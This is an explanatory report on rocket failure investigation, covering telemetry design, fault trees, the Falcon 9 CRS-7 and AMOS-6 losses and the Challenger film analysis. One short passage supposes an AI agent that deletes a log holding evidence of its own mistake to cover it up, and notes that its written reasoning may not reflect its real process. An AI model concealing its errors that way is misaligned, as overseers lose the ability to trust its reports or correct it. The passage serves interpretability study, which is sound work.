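# Telemetry, film and wreckage in rocket failure investigations, and the comparison with AI interpretability

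## Why a destroyed rocket is hard to diagnose

Rocket failure investigators try to find out why a launch vehicle (the rocket that carries a satellite or spacecraft to orbit) failed and what its builders have to change before the next one flies. They use measurements the vehicle sent to the ground in flight, film, any hardware they can recover, and ground tests that try to reproduce the failure. They rarely have as much of this evidence as they would like, because the failure has usually destroyed the vehicle.

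The loss of a Falcon 9 rocket on 1 September 2016 shows how hard diagnosis can be. SpaceX, which builds the Falcon 9, was preparing to test-fire the rocket's engines on a launch pad in Florida, with the AMOS-6 satellite already on top, when the upper part of the rocket exploded. CBS News reported that the fireball destroyed the $62 million rocket and the $195 million satellite. According to SpaceX's account, reproduced in SpaceRef's *SpaceX Anomaly Update 2 January 2017* (2017), only 93 milliseconds passed between the first odd reading and the loss of the upper part. Investigators had more than 3,000 streams of video and measurement data to search, and the work took four months.

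### The parts of a rocket

A rocket reaches orbit by shedding weight as it goes. It has two or more stages stacked together, each with its own engines and tanks. The first stage lifts everything off the ground, burns for a few minutes and drops away. The second stage, or upper stage, then carries on with a much lighter load. Nearly all of the weight at liftoff is propellant, which consists of fuel (often kerosene) and the oxygen to burn it. The rocket has to carry its own oxygen because there is no air above the atmosphere. The oxygen is stored as a liquid at about −183 °C.

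Propellant tanks have thin walls because extra metal reduces the payload a rocket can carry. They get much of their stiffness from the pressure inside, as a sealed drinks can does. The pressure would drop as the engines drain a tank, so the rocket feeds in helium from small vessels that hold it at very high pressure. On the Falcon 9, according to SpaceRef, each vessel has an aluminium liner under a carbon wrapping, and three of them sit inside the upper stage's oxygen tank. The cold there makes the helium denser, so each vessel can hold more. If a vessel bursts, the thin-walled, low-pressure tank around it probably will too.

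The payload fairing is a two-part shell around the satellite at the top of the rocket. Rick Obenschain, a NASA engineer, describes it in the agency's *ASK Magazine* as a clamshell-shaped cover that protects the satellite early in the flight. Once the air thins out, the fairing is dead weight, and the rocket has to drop it. If the fairing stays on, the rocket does not explode, but it ends up too slow and too low for orbit and falls back to Earth.

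### Where the evidence goes

Fire is the most obvious way to lose evidence. A rocket carries its fuel and oxygen close together, and when a tank breaks open the two mix and burn. The heat melts aluminium, burns through wiring and can wipe out the marks on a broken surface that a metallurgist would use to work out how the part broke.

A rocket that fails in flight also breaks up. If it turns sideways, the air rushing past will tear it apart, and if it strays off course, safety officers on the ground can blow it up. The pieces break again when they land. Investigators therefore have to ask whether each broken part they find, such as a cracked pipe, caused the accident or was damaged by it.

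Investigators often recover no wreckage, because rockets mostly launch over the sea, where falling stages are least likely to hit anyone. Obenschain led the inquiry into a satellite launch that failed because the fairing stayed on. He says the main reason his board never settled on why it stayed on was that the hardware lay on the ocean floor near Antarctica.

Failures on the ground are easier to diagnose. *Root Cause Investigation (RCI) Best Practices Guide Product Overview* (Duphily, 2014), a summary of advice compiled by several American space companies, notes that many investigations of ground failures confirm the cause quickly because the hardware is there to examine. The AMOS-6 investigators had debris, video from ground cameras, and data from the cables that connect a rocket to its pad, but they still took four months.

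Investigators also normally have only one failure to study, and must rely on the evidence it left. A carmaker whose gearbox keeps failing, by contrast, can compare a hundred broken gearboxes to find what they share. Duphily lists low volume and high value among the special problems of space hardware, and the rocket in Obenschain's inquiry belonged to a type that had flown only eight times, typically with years between launches.

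### An invented failure

The vocabulary of these investigations is easiest to learn from a made-up case. A two-stage rocket is five minutes into its flight, with the upper stage burning. The gas above the liquid in the oxygen tank is at its normal pressure of 3.0 bar, about three times air pressure at sea level. Then, within 0.4 seconds, the pressure climbs to 4.5 bar, above the tank's design limit of 4.2 bar. The tank bursts, and the control room's screens freeze.

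The control room was watching telemetry, the measurements that a vehicle takes with onboard sensors and sends to the ground by radio or cable while it operates. A channel is one stream of measurements, usually from one sensor, and its sampling rate is the number of times a second the system reads it. Loss of signal is the moment after which no more data arrives from the vehicle. In the invented flight, this happens when the tank bursts and destroys the radio's power supply, so nobody on the ground has measurements from any later moment.

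The investigators now draw a fault tree, a diagram that breaks the failure into its possible causes so that evidence can rule branches out. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's manual on the method, describes it as working backwards. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top, asks what could cause it, and then asks the same about each cause. Logic gates connect the levels. An OR gate means that any one of the faults below is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate means that all of them have to occur together.

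Here the top event is "the oxygen tank bursts". The OR gate below it has two branches. Either the wall was weak and gave way at normal pressure, or the wall was sound and the pressure went too high. The high-pressure branch needs an AND gate because the tank has a relief valve. For the pressure to reach 4.5 bar, something had to raise it and the valve had to release gas too slowly to compensate. The investigators have two candidates for what raised the pressure. A helium pipe inside the tank may have leaked and let in far too much gas, or a short circuit in the wiring may have heated the gas already there.

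The pressure data rule out a weak tank wall, because a weak wall would have burst at about 3.0 bar and this tank burst after the pressure had climbed to 4.5 bar. The leak and the short circuit remain possible causes.

Stamatelatos and colleagues caution that any fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judges realistic. If the actual cause is one that nobody on the team thought of, the tree has no branch for it, and the evidence will not lead the team to it until someone adds one.

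### Two causes and one pressure reading

Whether the investigators can get any further depends on which sensors the rocket carried. For a gas in a closed space, pressure is proportional to the amount of gas multiplied by its temperature, with the temperature in kelvin, which counts from absolute zero:

P₂ / P₁ = (n₂ / n₁) × (T₂ / T₁)

P is the pressure, n the amount of gas and T the temperature, before (1) and after (2). We assume the gas started at 200 kelvin, and we ignore any oxygen that boils off and the small change in the volume above the liquid.

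If the helium pipe leaked and let in two-thirds more gas from a store at 90 kelvin, the mixture would cool from 200 to about 180 kelvin. (Mixing alone would cool it further, but the incoming gas also compresses the gas already there, which warms it.) With 1.67 times as much gas at 0.9 times the temperature, the pressure would be 1.5 times as high. If a short circuit instead heated the original gas from 200 to 300 kelvin, the pressure would also be 1.5 times as high.

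| | Amount of gas | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | 100% | 200 K | 3.0 bar |
| Helium leak | 167% | 180 K | 4.5 bar |
| Short circuit | 100% | 300 K | 4.5 bar |

If a rocket's only sensor is a pressure sensor in the tank, investigators can't tell which of the two causes destroyed it. Suppose they initially think the causes are equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds by the probability of the reading under one cause divided by its probability under the other. Both causes predict 4.5 bar, so this ratio is one and the odds stay even. A more accurate pressure sensor, or ten more pressure sensors, would not change the odds.

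A thermometer reading settles whether the cause was a leak or a short circuit. If the thermometer is normally accurate to within 10 kelvin and its last reading is 183 kelvin, that is almost exactly what a leak would have produced. A short circuit would have produced a reading 117 kelvin higher, a difference of more than eleven times the thermometer's usual error.

The telemetry system has to read the thermometer often enough, though. If it takes one reading a second, there is only a 40 per cent chance of a reading during the 0.4-second pressure rise. Otherwise the last recorded temperature is a normal 200 kelvin from just before the rise, which both causes predict, so it doesn't help investigators tell them apart.

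Investigators might still be able to tell the leak from the short circuit. If a ship recovered the wreckage, a split pipe would point to the leak and a melted wire to the short circuit, provided that someone could show that the explosion had not caused the damage. Investigators might also build a copy of the tank and test how fast each fault raises the pressure, since the two curves might differ in shape even though they end at the same pressure.

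### From the pipe to the reason for the pipe

Suppose the thermometer worked and the leak caused the failure. The investigators then know the proximate cause, the physical event that directly produced the failure. They do not yet know the root cause, the underlying reason the proximate cause could occur, which someone must fix to prevent a repeat.

In its rules for investigating mishaps, NASA (2006) defines proximate and root causes as factors without which the outcome would not have occurred. A proximate cause is an event or condition that led directly to the outcome, while a root cause has to be organisational. Intermediate causes lie between the two. In the invented case, the intermediate cause is that a technician overtightened a fitting on the helium pipe, which then cracked in flight. The root cause might be that the factory changed the design of the fitting and nobody was responsible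 for updating the assembly instructions. If the pipe is replaced but the instructions stay the same, the next technician will overtighten the fitting too. The 2006 text is an old edition. NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025) reports that the agency was by then two versions further on, with another nearly ready.

Duphily's definition of a root cause does not require an organisational factor. It covers the ultimate cause or causes, of any kind, whose removal would have prevented the failure. In practice the difference mostly affects when an investigation may stop. NASA's rule is to continue "until organizational factors have been identified or until data are exhausted", so an investigation may end without finding an organisational cause if the data run out.

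The data may not be enough to find the root cause. Telemetry will not show that a factory forgot to update its instructions; investigators learn this from paperwork and interviews. But they need to know what physically failed before they know whose paperwork to read. Although Obenschain's board held more than seventy interviews in its first three weeks, it could not name a root cause because it could not say which component had failed. Some inquiries stop even earlier. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* quotes Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, complaining that earlier inquiries into thruster trouble on Boeing's Starliner capsule "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause".

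### The claim under test

This suggests that engineers can learn from a failure only if they can use the surviving record to tell one possible cause from another. If so, the size of the record matters much less than whether it contains a measurement that would have been different had the cause been different.

The claim is probably too strong. If two causes remain, engineers can fix both. They can reroute the wiring and replace the pipe, then fly again without learning which was to blame. Obenschain defends his board this way, arguing that it had "surrounded" the real cause with a short list of possible causes and recommended a remedy for each. This works if the list is short, the remedies are affordable and the real cause is on the list. None of these conditions is certain to hold, and the last is the hardest to check, because a cause that nobody put on the fault tree is also missing from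 the list. Duphily reports that some space programmes fixed what they believed was the root cause, and the failure happened again.

### The equivalent record for an AI system

Engineers who build AI systems also have to explain failures from a partial record. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is a very long series of simple calculations. Training sets the network's weights, a large collection of numbers that stay the same from one use to the next. The network combines each input with the weights layer by layer, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Activations are different for every input, and they are normally lost after the network produces its output unless someone has arranged to save them.

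Developers usually keep a transcript of each run of an AI agent (a system that acts by running commands and using software). The transcript stores the agent's inputs, outputs, tool use and chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its activations and weights.

An AI agent's action can also have two possible causes. Suppose an agent told to tidy a folder deletes a log file that contained evidence of its own earlier mistake. It may have classed the log as clutter, or it may have been covering up the mistake. The command in the transcript is the same in both cases, just as the pressure was 4.5 bar in both. The chain of thought may help if it reflects the process that led to the command, but an investigator cannot assume that it does. Interpretability researchers hope that activations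 could distinguish the two causes, as a thermometer could for the pressure reading.

A burst rocket tank is gone, but the developers of an AI model that misbehaved still have its weights and can run it again. On the other hand, rocket engineers know what a thermometer measures, while what a given activation measures is still a research question. How much these differences matter depends on what rocket investigators have been able to prove from their records, so this report covers the rocket evidence first and then the comparison.

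## Telemetry: how sensor data is taken, sent and read after a failure

In the invented failure, investigators could use one thermometer reading to distinguish a helium leak from a short circuit, provided the rocket took the reading at the right moment and sent it before the tank burst. On a real rocket, this depends on a chain of equipment running from a sensor on a pipe or tank to a recorder on the ground. Investigators can lose the measurement they need at any link, and engineers decide most of what the chain can carry when they design it, long before anyone knows what will fail.

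### From the sensor to the ground

A pressure sensor usually contains a thin metal disc with the gas on one side. The gas bends the disc and stretches fine strips of foil on its surface. This changes the foil's electrical resistance, and a circuit converts the change into a voltage. A thermocouple, a joint between two different metals, produces a voltage that varies with temperature. An accelerometer measures vibration and changes of speed, often with a crystal that releases electric charge when the motion squeezes it.

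These voltages are small. If the pressure sensor in the invented tank produces 30 millivolts at 5 bar, it produces only 18 at the normal 3 bar, and interference from a nearby motor could obscure that. A circuit close to the sensor therefore amplifies the voltage and filters out noise. Engineers call this step signal conditioning, and the pressure range they choose for it may limit what investigators can learn later. If the circuit reaches its maximum output at 5 bar, a surge to 9 bar looks the same as a surge to 5. If the engineers set the maximum at 50 bar instead, ordinary readings occupy a tenth as much of the scale and small changes become harder to see.

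Next, a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals and writes each measurement as a whole number. With 16 bits it can distinguish 65,536 levels, so over a 5-bar range each step is less than a ten-thousandth of a bar. In a failure investigation, the interval between readings usually matters more than the size of the steps. To capture a vibration, the converter has to take more than two readings per cycle. With fewer, the record is misleading. For example, a part that vibrates 90 times a second, read 100 times a second, appears to vibrate 10 times a second. One job of the filter is to remove vibrations that are too fast for the converter, so that they don't appear in the record at a false frequency.

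A rocket with thousands of sensors cannot carry a separate radio for each. Randolph, in *Telemetry Systems*, an account of missile and satellite telemetry from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, writes that nearly all such systems must put many channels on each radio link, so they need multiplexing, which combines several signals into one. The simplest method is for the sensors to take turns. Early rockets used a commutator, a switch that connected to each sensor in order and then started again. One full round makes a frame. Each frame opens with a fixed pattern of bits that marks its start, and the ground equipment matches each number to its sensor by its position in the frame. Engineers can give a fast-changing channel several places in every frame, and a slow one a single place in every tenth frame.

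The vehicle's transmitter then sends the stream to ground stations. A rocket soon drops below the horizon of the station nearest the launch pad, so other stations have to pick up the signal. During the Apollo programme NASA kept three separate ground networks for telemetry, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities. The stations record the stream and its arrival time. The data they have received survives if the vehicle explodes, which is the main reason for sending measurements by radio.

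### What the radio link can carry

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how quickly the stream fills up. Suppose a rocket has 3,000 channels, reads each of them 100 times a second and uses 16 bits for each reading:

3,000 × 100 × 16 = 4,800,000 bits per second

That is 4.8 megabits a second, roughly what a household needs to stream one high-definition film. A home connection would manage it easily, but a rocket has to manage it with a small transmitter while it flies away from the receiver. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that a radio link has a maximum error-free data rate:

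C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the width of the radio band the link occupies), and S/N is the signal strength divided by the noise strength. With a bandwidth of one megahertz and a signal 31 times as strong as the noise, the limit is 5 megabits a second, so the 4.8-megabit stream just fits. If the rocket then doubles its distance, the signal falls to a quarter of its strength and the limit drops to about 3.1 megabits a second. The engineers can ask for more bandwidth, but they share the radio spectrum with other users. They can also carry a stronger transmitter, which adds weight and uses more electrical power. If they can do neither, they have to send less data.

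Vibration sensors make the choice hardest. Twenty accelerometers read 10,000 times a second would take 3.2 megabits a second, two-thirds of the illustrative budget. The remaining 1.6 megabits would allow the other 2,980 channels about 34 readings a second each, instead of 100. Engineers therefore read each quantity about as often as they expect it to change. *Command and Telemetry Systems* (Chapman, Critchlow and Mann, 1963) describes how Telstar, an early communications satellite, sent data on 112 items once a minute. That rate is reasonable for a satellite that warms and cools slowly, but it would be close to useless for a tank that bursts in under a second.

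An onboard recorder, like the one on the shuttle Columbia, isn't limited by the radio link, but someone has to find it after the failure. For most rockets, the data that reached the ground by radio is the only record of what the sensors measured.

### From a few check points to thousands of channels

Rocket telemetry goes back to the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany developed at Peenemünde during the Second World War. Some records of the first V-2 flights, in 1942, look like they came from telemetry. *Technical Data on the Development of the A4 V-2* (Schulze, 1965) lists events compiled from the Peenemünde papers. For the flight of 16 August 1942, it gives an electrical failure 4 seconds after launch, a departure from the planned path at 20 seconds and engine cut-off at 45 seconds, with the missile at 11,720 metres.

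Walter Dornberger, who ran the programme for the German army, remembered it differently. In *The German V-2* (1963), he wrote that his engineers had no telemetry until the last weeks of 1943, and that even then it covered only a handful of check points on the missile. Ground stations along the shore tracked the early flights, which would explain how engineers knew heights and speeds, but not so easily how they knew of an electrical failure inside the missile. Dornberger was writing twenty years later and may have forgotten some early trials, but he was clear that most of the time his engineers had no idea what had caused a failure and had to rely on long ground testing of every part.

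In January 1944 a missile from the new underground factory blew up three seconds after ignition. The engineer in charge of the test stand complained that they had spent a million marks to guess at what an instrument costing about as much as a small motorcycle could have measured.

Telemetry was little help at first. Dornberger recalled that in the test firings from Poland a tenth of the missiles fell back on the launch site, a fifth exploded on the way up, and two-fifths flew the whole course and then exploded two or three miles above the ground. He wrote that from the telemetry of these flights "we could determine only what happened after the primary failure had occurred". Once a missile is breaking up, its readings become erratic in much the same way whatever the cause. The engineers needed a measurement from before the break-up, in the place where it started, and in May 1944 they began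 to measure temperatures at the tip of the missile to investigate the mid-air explosions.

According to Dornberger, German engineers found the cause in the last months of the war. The missile's skin was weak near the nose, and air friction heated it on the way down until it fluttered and burst. Air then rushed in and blew the missile apart. Riveting a band around the weak section helped noticeably. Fourmilab, a website that reviewed the memoirs of the Soviet rocket engineer Boris Chertok, credits the solution to Soviet engineers, who copied the V-2 after the war and studied the telemetry from their own flights. The two accounts may both be true, since a partial German fix would have left the Soviets something to explain. In both, engineers found the answer late, after many flights.

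The Americans also flew captured V-2s, with scientific instruments in place of the warhead. According to American Spacecraft, an online history, the Naval Research Laboratory set up ground stations at the White Sands range to record the signals from these flights, and built a transmitter for them whose first version had 23 channels. The wartime German system had reported about four quantities.

The commutators on the Saturn rockets of the 1960s cycled so fast that the ground computer could not keep up. Apollo Explorer reports that the computer received about one in every 120 measurements from the high-speed commutator. From mid-1962 engineers worked on a faster system that attached a 12-bit address to the readings, enough to label 4,096 measurements, and stored each reading in its own place in the computer's memory. By 2015 a single Falcon 9 flight produced more than 3,000 channels of telemetry.

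### Putting the readings in order

After a failure, investigators have thousands of columns of sensor readings, most of which became abnormal at about the same time. A burst tank cuts wires, shakes accelerometers and starves engines within a fraction of a second. Because an effect cannot come before its cause, investigators search for the cause by looking for the reading that changed first.

Working out the order of events is hard because a channel's first odd reading always comes some time after the event. A thermometer in a metal sleeve has to warm up before it shows a rise in temperature. A channel read ten times a second may record a change up to a tenth of a second late. The clocks on two of the rocket's computers may differ by a few milliseconds. If the pressure appears to rise 5 milliseconds before an accelerometer registers a jolt, but the timing is uncertain by 10 milliseconds, investigators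 can't tell which came first. They have to work out each channel's delay and correct for it before they can rely on the order.

With good enough timing they can also work out where something broke. When a metal part snaps, the crack sends a pulse of sound through the surrounding structure, and sensors nearer the break pick it up sooner. Take a tank of length L with an accelerometer at each end, A and B, and let the break be a distance x from A. If sound travels through the metal at speed v, the pulse reaches A after x/v seconds and B after (L − x)/v seconds. The difference between the two arrival times, Δt, is the time at B minus the time at A:

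Δt = (L − 2x)/v

Rearranging gives the position of the break:

x = (L − vΔt)/2

Suppose the tank is 4 metres long and sound travels through its wall at 5,000 metres per second. If the pulse reaches B 0.4 milliseconds after it reaches A, it travelled 2 metres farther to B, so the break was (4 − 2)/2 = 1 metre from A. If the pulse reaches both ends at the same time, the break was in the middle.

The method's weakness is its sensitivity to timing. An error in Δt shifts the calculated position of the break by half the distance that sound travels in that time. An error of 0.1 milliseconds shifts it by 0.25 metres, which is still accurate enough to distinguish brackets that are well apart. An error of 1 millisecond shifts it by 2.5 metres and makes the result worthless, since the longest possible delay between the two ends of this tank is only 0.8 milliseconds. To time the pulse to 0.1 milliseconds,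 the system has to read the accelerometers about 10,000 times a second, the rate that used up two-thirds of the radio budget with only twenty sensors.

Even with perfect clocks, the calculated location depends on the path the sound took. Sound travels at about 900 metres per second in liquid oxygen, much slower than in metal, so a pulse that crosses the liquid for part of the way will arrive later than the formula predicts. Investigators can test the formula by tapping a similar tank at known points and comparing those points with the calculated locations.

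### The loss of CRS-7

On 28 June 2015 SpaceX launched a Falcon 9 from Cape Canaveral on CRS-7, its seventh contracted supply flight for NASA. The rocket's Dragon capsule carried nearly two tonnes of cargo for the International Space Station. About 139 seconds after liftoff, while the first stage was still burning, the oxygen tank in the upper stage burst. Seradata's *It was probably a design error what done it* (2018) puts the rocket's altitude at 45 kilometres.

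The video timeline in NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018) starts with gas escaping from the upper stage and ends, just over eight seconds later, with the rocket breaking up completely. The first stage, which had no fault, kept firing. Dragon came off the top about 2.7 seconds after the gas appeared, survived, and kept transmitting until it fell below the horizon.

SpaceX published its first explanation three weeks after the CRS-7 failure. Its *CRS-7 Investigation Update* (2015) reports that only 0.893 seconds passed between the first indication of a problem and the loss of all telemetry. The investigators had more than 3,000 channels, as well as video and debris, and spent thousands of hours matching data from the rocket's different systems to the millisecond. If every channel had recorded 100 readings a second, a rate chosen for illustration, each would have produced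 about 89 readings in that interval, and all the channels together would have produced roughly half a megabyte of data.

The company concluded that the failure was probably caused by a strut, one of several hundred metal supports on the vehicle. The strut helped hold down a helium vessel inside the oxygen tank. Such a vessel tends to float because it is lighter than the liquid oxygen it displaces. Suppose a vessel weighs 100 kilograms and displaces 250 kilograms of oxygen. On the launch pad it pulls upwards with a force equal to the weight of 150 kilograms, or about 330 pounds. In flight the pull grows with the rocket's acceleration, which rises as the first stage burns propellant and gets lighter. When everything on board feels four times as heavy as normal, the vessel pulls with about 1,320 pounds. A strut can therefore survive the launch and break two minutes later, even if nothing has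 gone wrong in between.

SpaceX estimated that the strut failed about 138 seconds into the flight, under a load of 2,000 pounds, although its supplier had certified the design for 10,000. The vessel came loose, the helium system broke open, and the pressure in the tank rose until the tank burst. SpaceX stressed that the findings were preliminary.

No sensor could show the strut breaking directly. With several hundred struts, the data rate alone is a problem. Putting a load gauge on each of 300 struts and reading it 1,000 times a second would take 4.8 megabits a second, the entire illustrative budget for 3,000 channels. Engineers put gauges on the parts they expect to cause trouble, and SpaceX did not expect trouble from these struts because it had flown several thousand of them without a known failure.

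### NASA checks the answer

SpaceX ran the main investigation of its 2015 launch failure, as was normal under the rules of the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches (Spaceflight Now, *NASA releases summary of investigation into SpaceX's 2015 launch failure*, 2018). NASA had a seat on the investigation team but no vote. In August 2015 it asked its Launch Services Program, which buys rocket launches for its science missions, to carry out a separate review.

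The NASA reviewers built their own millisecond-by-millisecond timeline from the telemetry. They found no slow deterioration before the event, and estimated that the rocket went from flying normally to burning within 800 to 900 milliseconds, which agrees with SpaceX's figure. They then used thousands of normal readings to rule out every main branch of the fault tree except the upper stage. A normal reading is useful evidence against a suspected cause if that cause would have made the reading abnormal. For example, if an engine in the first stage had caused the accident, its pressures or temperatures should have changed first, and they did not.

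That left the upper stage, where more than one fault could explain some of the readings. A pipe carries liquid oxygen from its tank down through the much warmer kerosene to the engine. The pipe has a double wall with a narrow gap. The reviewers asked what would happen if liquid leaked into the gap and let heat through. The oxygen in the pipe might boil and shoot up into the oxygen tank like a geyser.

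They first ruled out a kerosene leak, after calculating that it could not transfer enough heat. A leak of oxygen into the gap looked more dangerous in the computer models, so NASA engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama built a test rig. They used liquid nitrogen as a safe substitute for oxygen and a water bath made from 55-gallon drums to imitate the warm kerosene, and they tried 15 combinations of leak size and vent size. More heat got through than with a kerosene leak, but not enough to cause a geyser within 800 to 900 milliseconds, which was how quickly the telemetry showed the failure had happened.

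The reviewers could not fully explain nine of the 115 telemetry indications from the final interval. They agreed with SpaceX that the tank had burst, and found it credible that part of a strut had broken, releasing a helium vessel that burst the tank. The nine indications do not overturn this explanation, but they leave room for a detail that neither team had thought of. Their importance depends largely on whether they came early in the sequence or in the chaos at the end, which is not clear from the public summary.

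### Why the strut broke

The two teams disagreed about why the strut failed. SpaceX judged that the strut's end fitting, a threaded steel eye bolt, had most probably snapped because of a defect in the material. NASA's reviewers found this credible, but no more so than damage to the fitting during manufacture, incorrect installation of the strut, some other damage, or a break in another part of the strut.

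More telemetry of the same kind would not have settled whether the fitting broke because the metal was bad or because a technician had installed it badly. In either case, the vessel would have broken free and struck the top of the tank, and the pressure, vibration and temperature channels would have recorded the same events. SpaceX's photographs from the construction of the stage showed no visible flaw or damage, which counts against a crude installation mistake, but a photograph cannot show a fault inside a casting or a fine crack under a bolt. Investigators would probably have needed the broken fitting to determine the cause.

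NASA's main technical finding was that the fitting was an industrial-grade steel casting, not an aerospace-grade one, and that SpaceX had used it where its failure would destroy the rocket. The reviewers found that SpaceX had not adequately screened or tested the part, had not properly modelled the forces on it in flight, and had ignored the manufacturer's advice to use a safety factor of four to one, meaning the part should never carry more than a quarter of its rated load. They called this a design error and a credible cause of the accident.

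This conclusion is much less comfortable for SpaceX than a bad batch of metal from a supplier. It is also hard to reconcile with the numbers SpaceX had published. A strut certified for 10,000 pounds and loaded to 2,000 has a margin of five to one, which is better than the manufacturer recommended. Perhaps the eye bolt had a lower rating than the complete strut, or perhaps SpaceX's early estimate of the load was too low. NASA's public summary has no load figures, so an outside reader cannot tell. The design criticism holds either way, because with a proper test programme SpaceX would have had a good chance of discovering that some of these fittings broke far below their rating.

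The disagreement made little difference to the repair. SpaceX stopped using the struts and added quality checks on its hardware, which dealt with both bad castings and badly designed joints. Obenschain's board had likewise recommended a remedy for each cause on its list. NASA was satisfied that the credible causes had been corrected or reduced before the next flight of that version of the Falcon 9, which successfully launched NASA's Jason-3 satellite on 17 January 2016. When NASA's summary came out, Good Morning America quoted a SpaceX spokesman who said the two investigations had reached the same conclusion, that SpaceX had dealt with every credible cause before it flew again. He was right about the remedies but left out the dispute about the design.

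Space.com's *NASA Investigation Linked 2015 Falcon 9 Failure to Design Error* reported that NASA completed its summary of the failure in late 2015 but released it only in March 2018, "to maintain historical data of the mishap". Until then, people outside the two organisations had mainly SpaceX's account of why the rocket failed. NASA's team did not identify a root cause in the agency's own sense of the term, because it did not assess how SpaceX managed the programme. The summary explains what was wrong with the choice of an industrial part, but not how that choice got through SpaceX's reviews.

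### The readings that never left the rocket

The NASA reviewers also found a fault in the telemetry system. When a system sends every channel on a fixed schedule, each reading leaves the vehicle within a known and very short time. SpaceX had switched to sending readings in network packets, as computers do over the internet, without a fixed time for each. A packet can wait in a buffer, an area of computer memory, until the link is free. This uses the link more efficiently, since a quiet channel doesn't need a place in every frame, and nobody would notice the delay in normal flight.

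The delay matters when the computer is about to be destroyed. If readings wait an average of 100 milliseconds in the buffer, then at 4.8 megabits a second about 60 kilobytes are lost when the stage breaks up. On CRS-7 that would have been the last ninth of the record. In the AMOS-6 explosion the following year, the entire sequence lasted 93 milliseconds, so the same delay would have erased all of it.

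NASA found that the new design had led to the loss of "substantial portions of the anomaly data" through buffering in the upper stage's flight computer. The reviewers tied the new packet system to the "Full Thrust" Falcon 9, a later version of the rocket, but CRS-7 flew on version 1.1. Most likely, SpaceX had already introduced some of the new system by June 2015, since CRS-7 was the only anomaly under review. NASA recommended that the company rethink its telemetry design and greatly improve the documentation.

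A buffer loses the newest readings, so the loss probably hindered the search for the first event less than it hindered the account of how the tank finally came apart. It may still have contributed to the nine unexplained indications. The lost measurements were in the flight computer's memory, but investigators could have recovered them only from a recorder built to survive the break-up.

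## Film, wreckage and onboard recorders

A telemetry channel measures one quantity at one spot that engineers chose before the flight. Film records everything in the camera's view, including parts with no sensors. Wreckage keeps the marks of heat and force on parts that nobody thought to measure. An onboard recorder keeps readings that were never sent by radio.

Investigators used film, wreckage and onboard recorders after the losses of two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The shuttle's crew flew in the orbiter, a winged craft that landed on a runway. At launch, the orbiter and two solid-fuel boosters were attached to the sides of a large external tank of liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen.

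### How film measures time and size

A film camera running at 40 frames a second takes a picture every 25 milliseconds. If a flame appears in one frame but not the one before, it started in those 25 milliseconds. Analysts can tell what time that was if the camera marked the time on the film. Otherwise they must match the film to an event with a known time, which can add as much as another 25 milliseconds of uncertainty.

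The size of an object on the film depends on the lens and the distance:

image size = object size × focal length / distance

The long-range cameras that tracked Challenger had focal lengths of 100 to 500 inches, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). From 20 miles away, the longest lens turns an object one metre wide into an image 0.4 millimetres wide. The shortest gives an image of 0.08 millimetres, in which a 25-centimetre hole would be 0.02 millimetres wide, close to the finest detail that ordinary film can hold. Television is worse, and the Commission's photo team judged NASA's launch-pad television good enough for day-to-day viewing but far short of what analysts need after a failure.

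### Smoke at the booster joint

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, concluded that hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster. Each shuttle booster was a steel tube about 3.7 metres across, which workers assembled from four segments at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings about 7 millimetres thick sealed each joint between segments.

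No flight controller noticed a problem before loss of signal, and the first evidence of an accident came from live television. Film analysts found much earlier signs by reviewing about 13 million frames, including film of previous launches. The table gives the main events, in seconds after booster ignition, as the Rogers Commission reconstructed them.

| Time | Film | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.678 | Grey smoke near the lowest joint of the right booster | Normal |
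| 58.788 | First flicker of flame near the same joint | Normal |
| 59.262 | Continuous flame | Normal |
| About 60 | Flame grows | Pressure in the right booster is lower than in the left |
| 64.660 | Flame changes shape and colour as hydrogen leaks from the tank | Hydrogen tank pressure confirms the leak |
| About 72.2 | | The two boosters start to turn at different rates |
| 73.124 | White vapour from the bottom of the hydrogen tank | |
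| 73.618 | | Last data received |

CBS News' *Voyage Into History* reports that George Hardy, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, told colleagues the day after the accident that the right booster's thrust had begun to drop at about 60 seconds. A leak almost anywhere in the booster would lower its pressure, so the pressure telemetry could show which booster had failed but not where it leaked. It also showed no sign of a problem in the first second of flight.

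Two cameras on the pad would have recorded exactly where the smoke came from, but neither was working. The joint leaked on the side facing the external tank, out of view of all the other cameras. Footage from some of them showed smoke drifting out from behind the booster, and each of these views limited where the smoke could have started. Analysts combined the limits on a computer drawing of the shuttle and narrowed the source to an arc between 270 and 310 degrees around the booster, about 1.3 metres of its circumference. They later placed the flame at about 305 degrees, within that arc.

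The smoke also helped the Commission reject another explanation, that the booster's steel wall had failed near the joint. If it had, the smoke at 0.678 seconds would have been an unrelated event in almost the same place. The Commission also calculated that a hole in the wall more than an inch across would have split the entire casing within milliseconds, and the film shows no such rupture.

Some of the film evidence is weaker than the figures suggest. After the first smoke, eight more puffs appeared between 0.836 and 2.5 seconds, or roughly four a second. The Commission noted that the whole shuttle was flexing at a similar rate after liftoff, about three times a second, and took this as a sign that the joint was opening and closing. But the photo team's list of times is much less regular, with gaps between puffs ranging from 0.11 to 0.41 seconds. The team also cautioned that the shuttle's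 motion could have caused some of the apparent puffing even if the smoke came out steadily.

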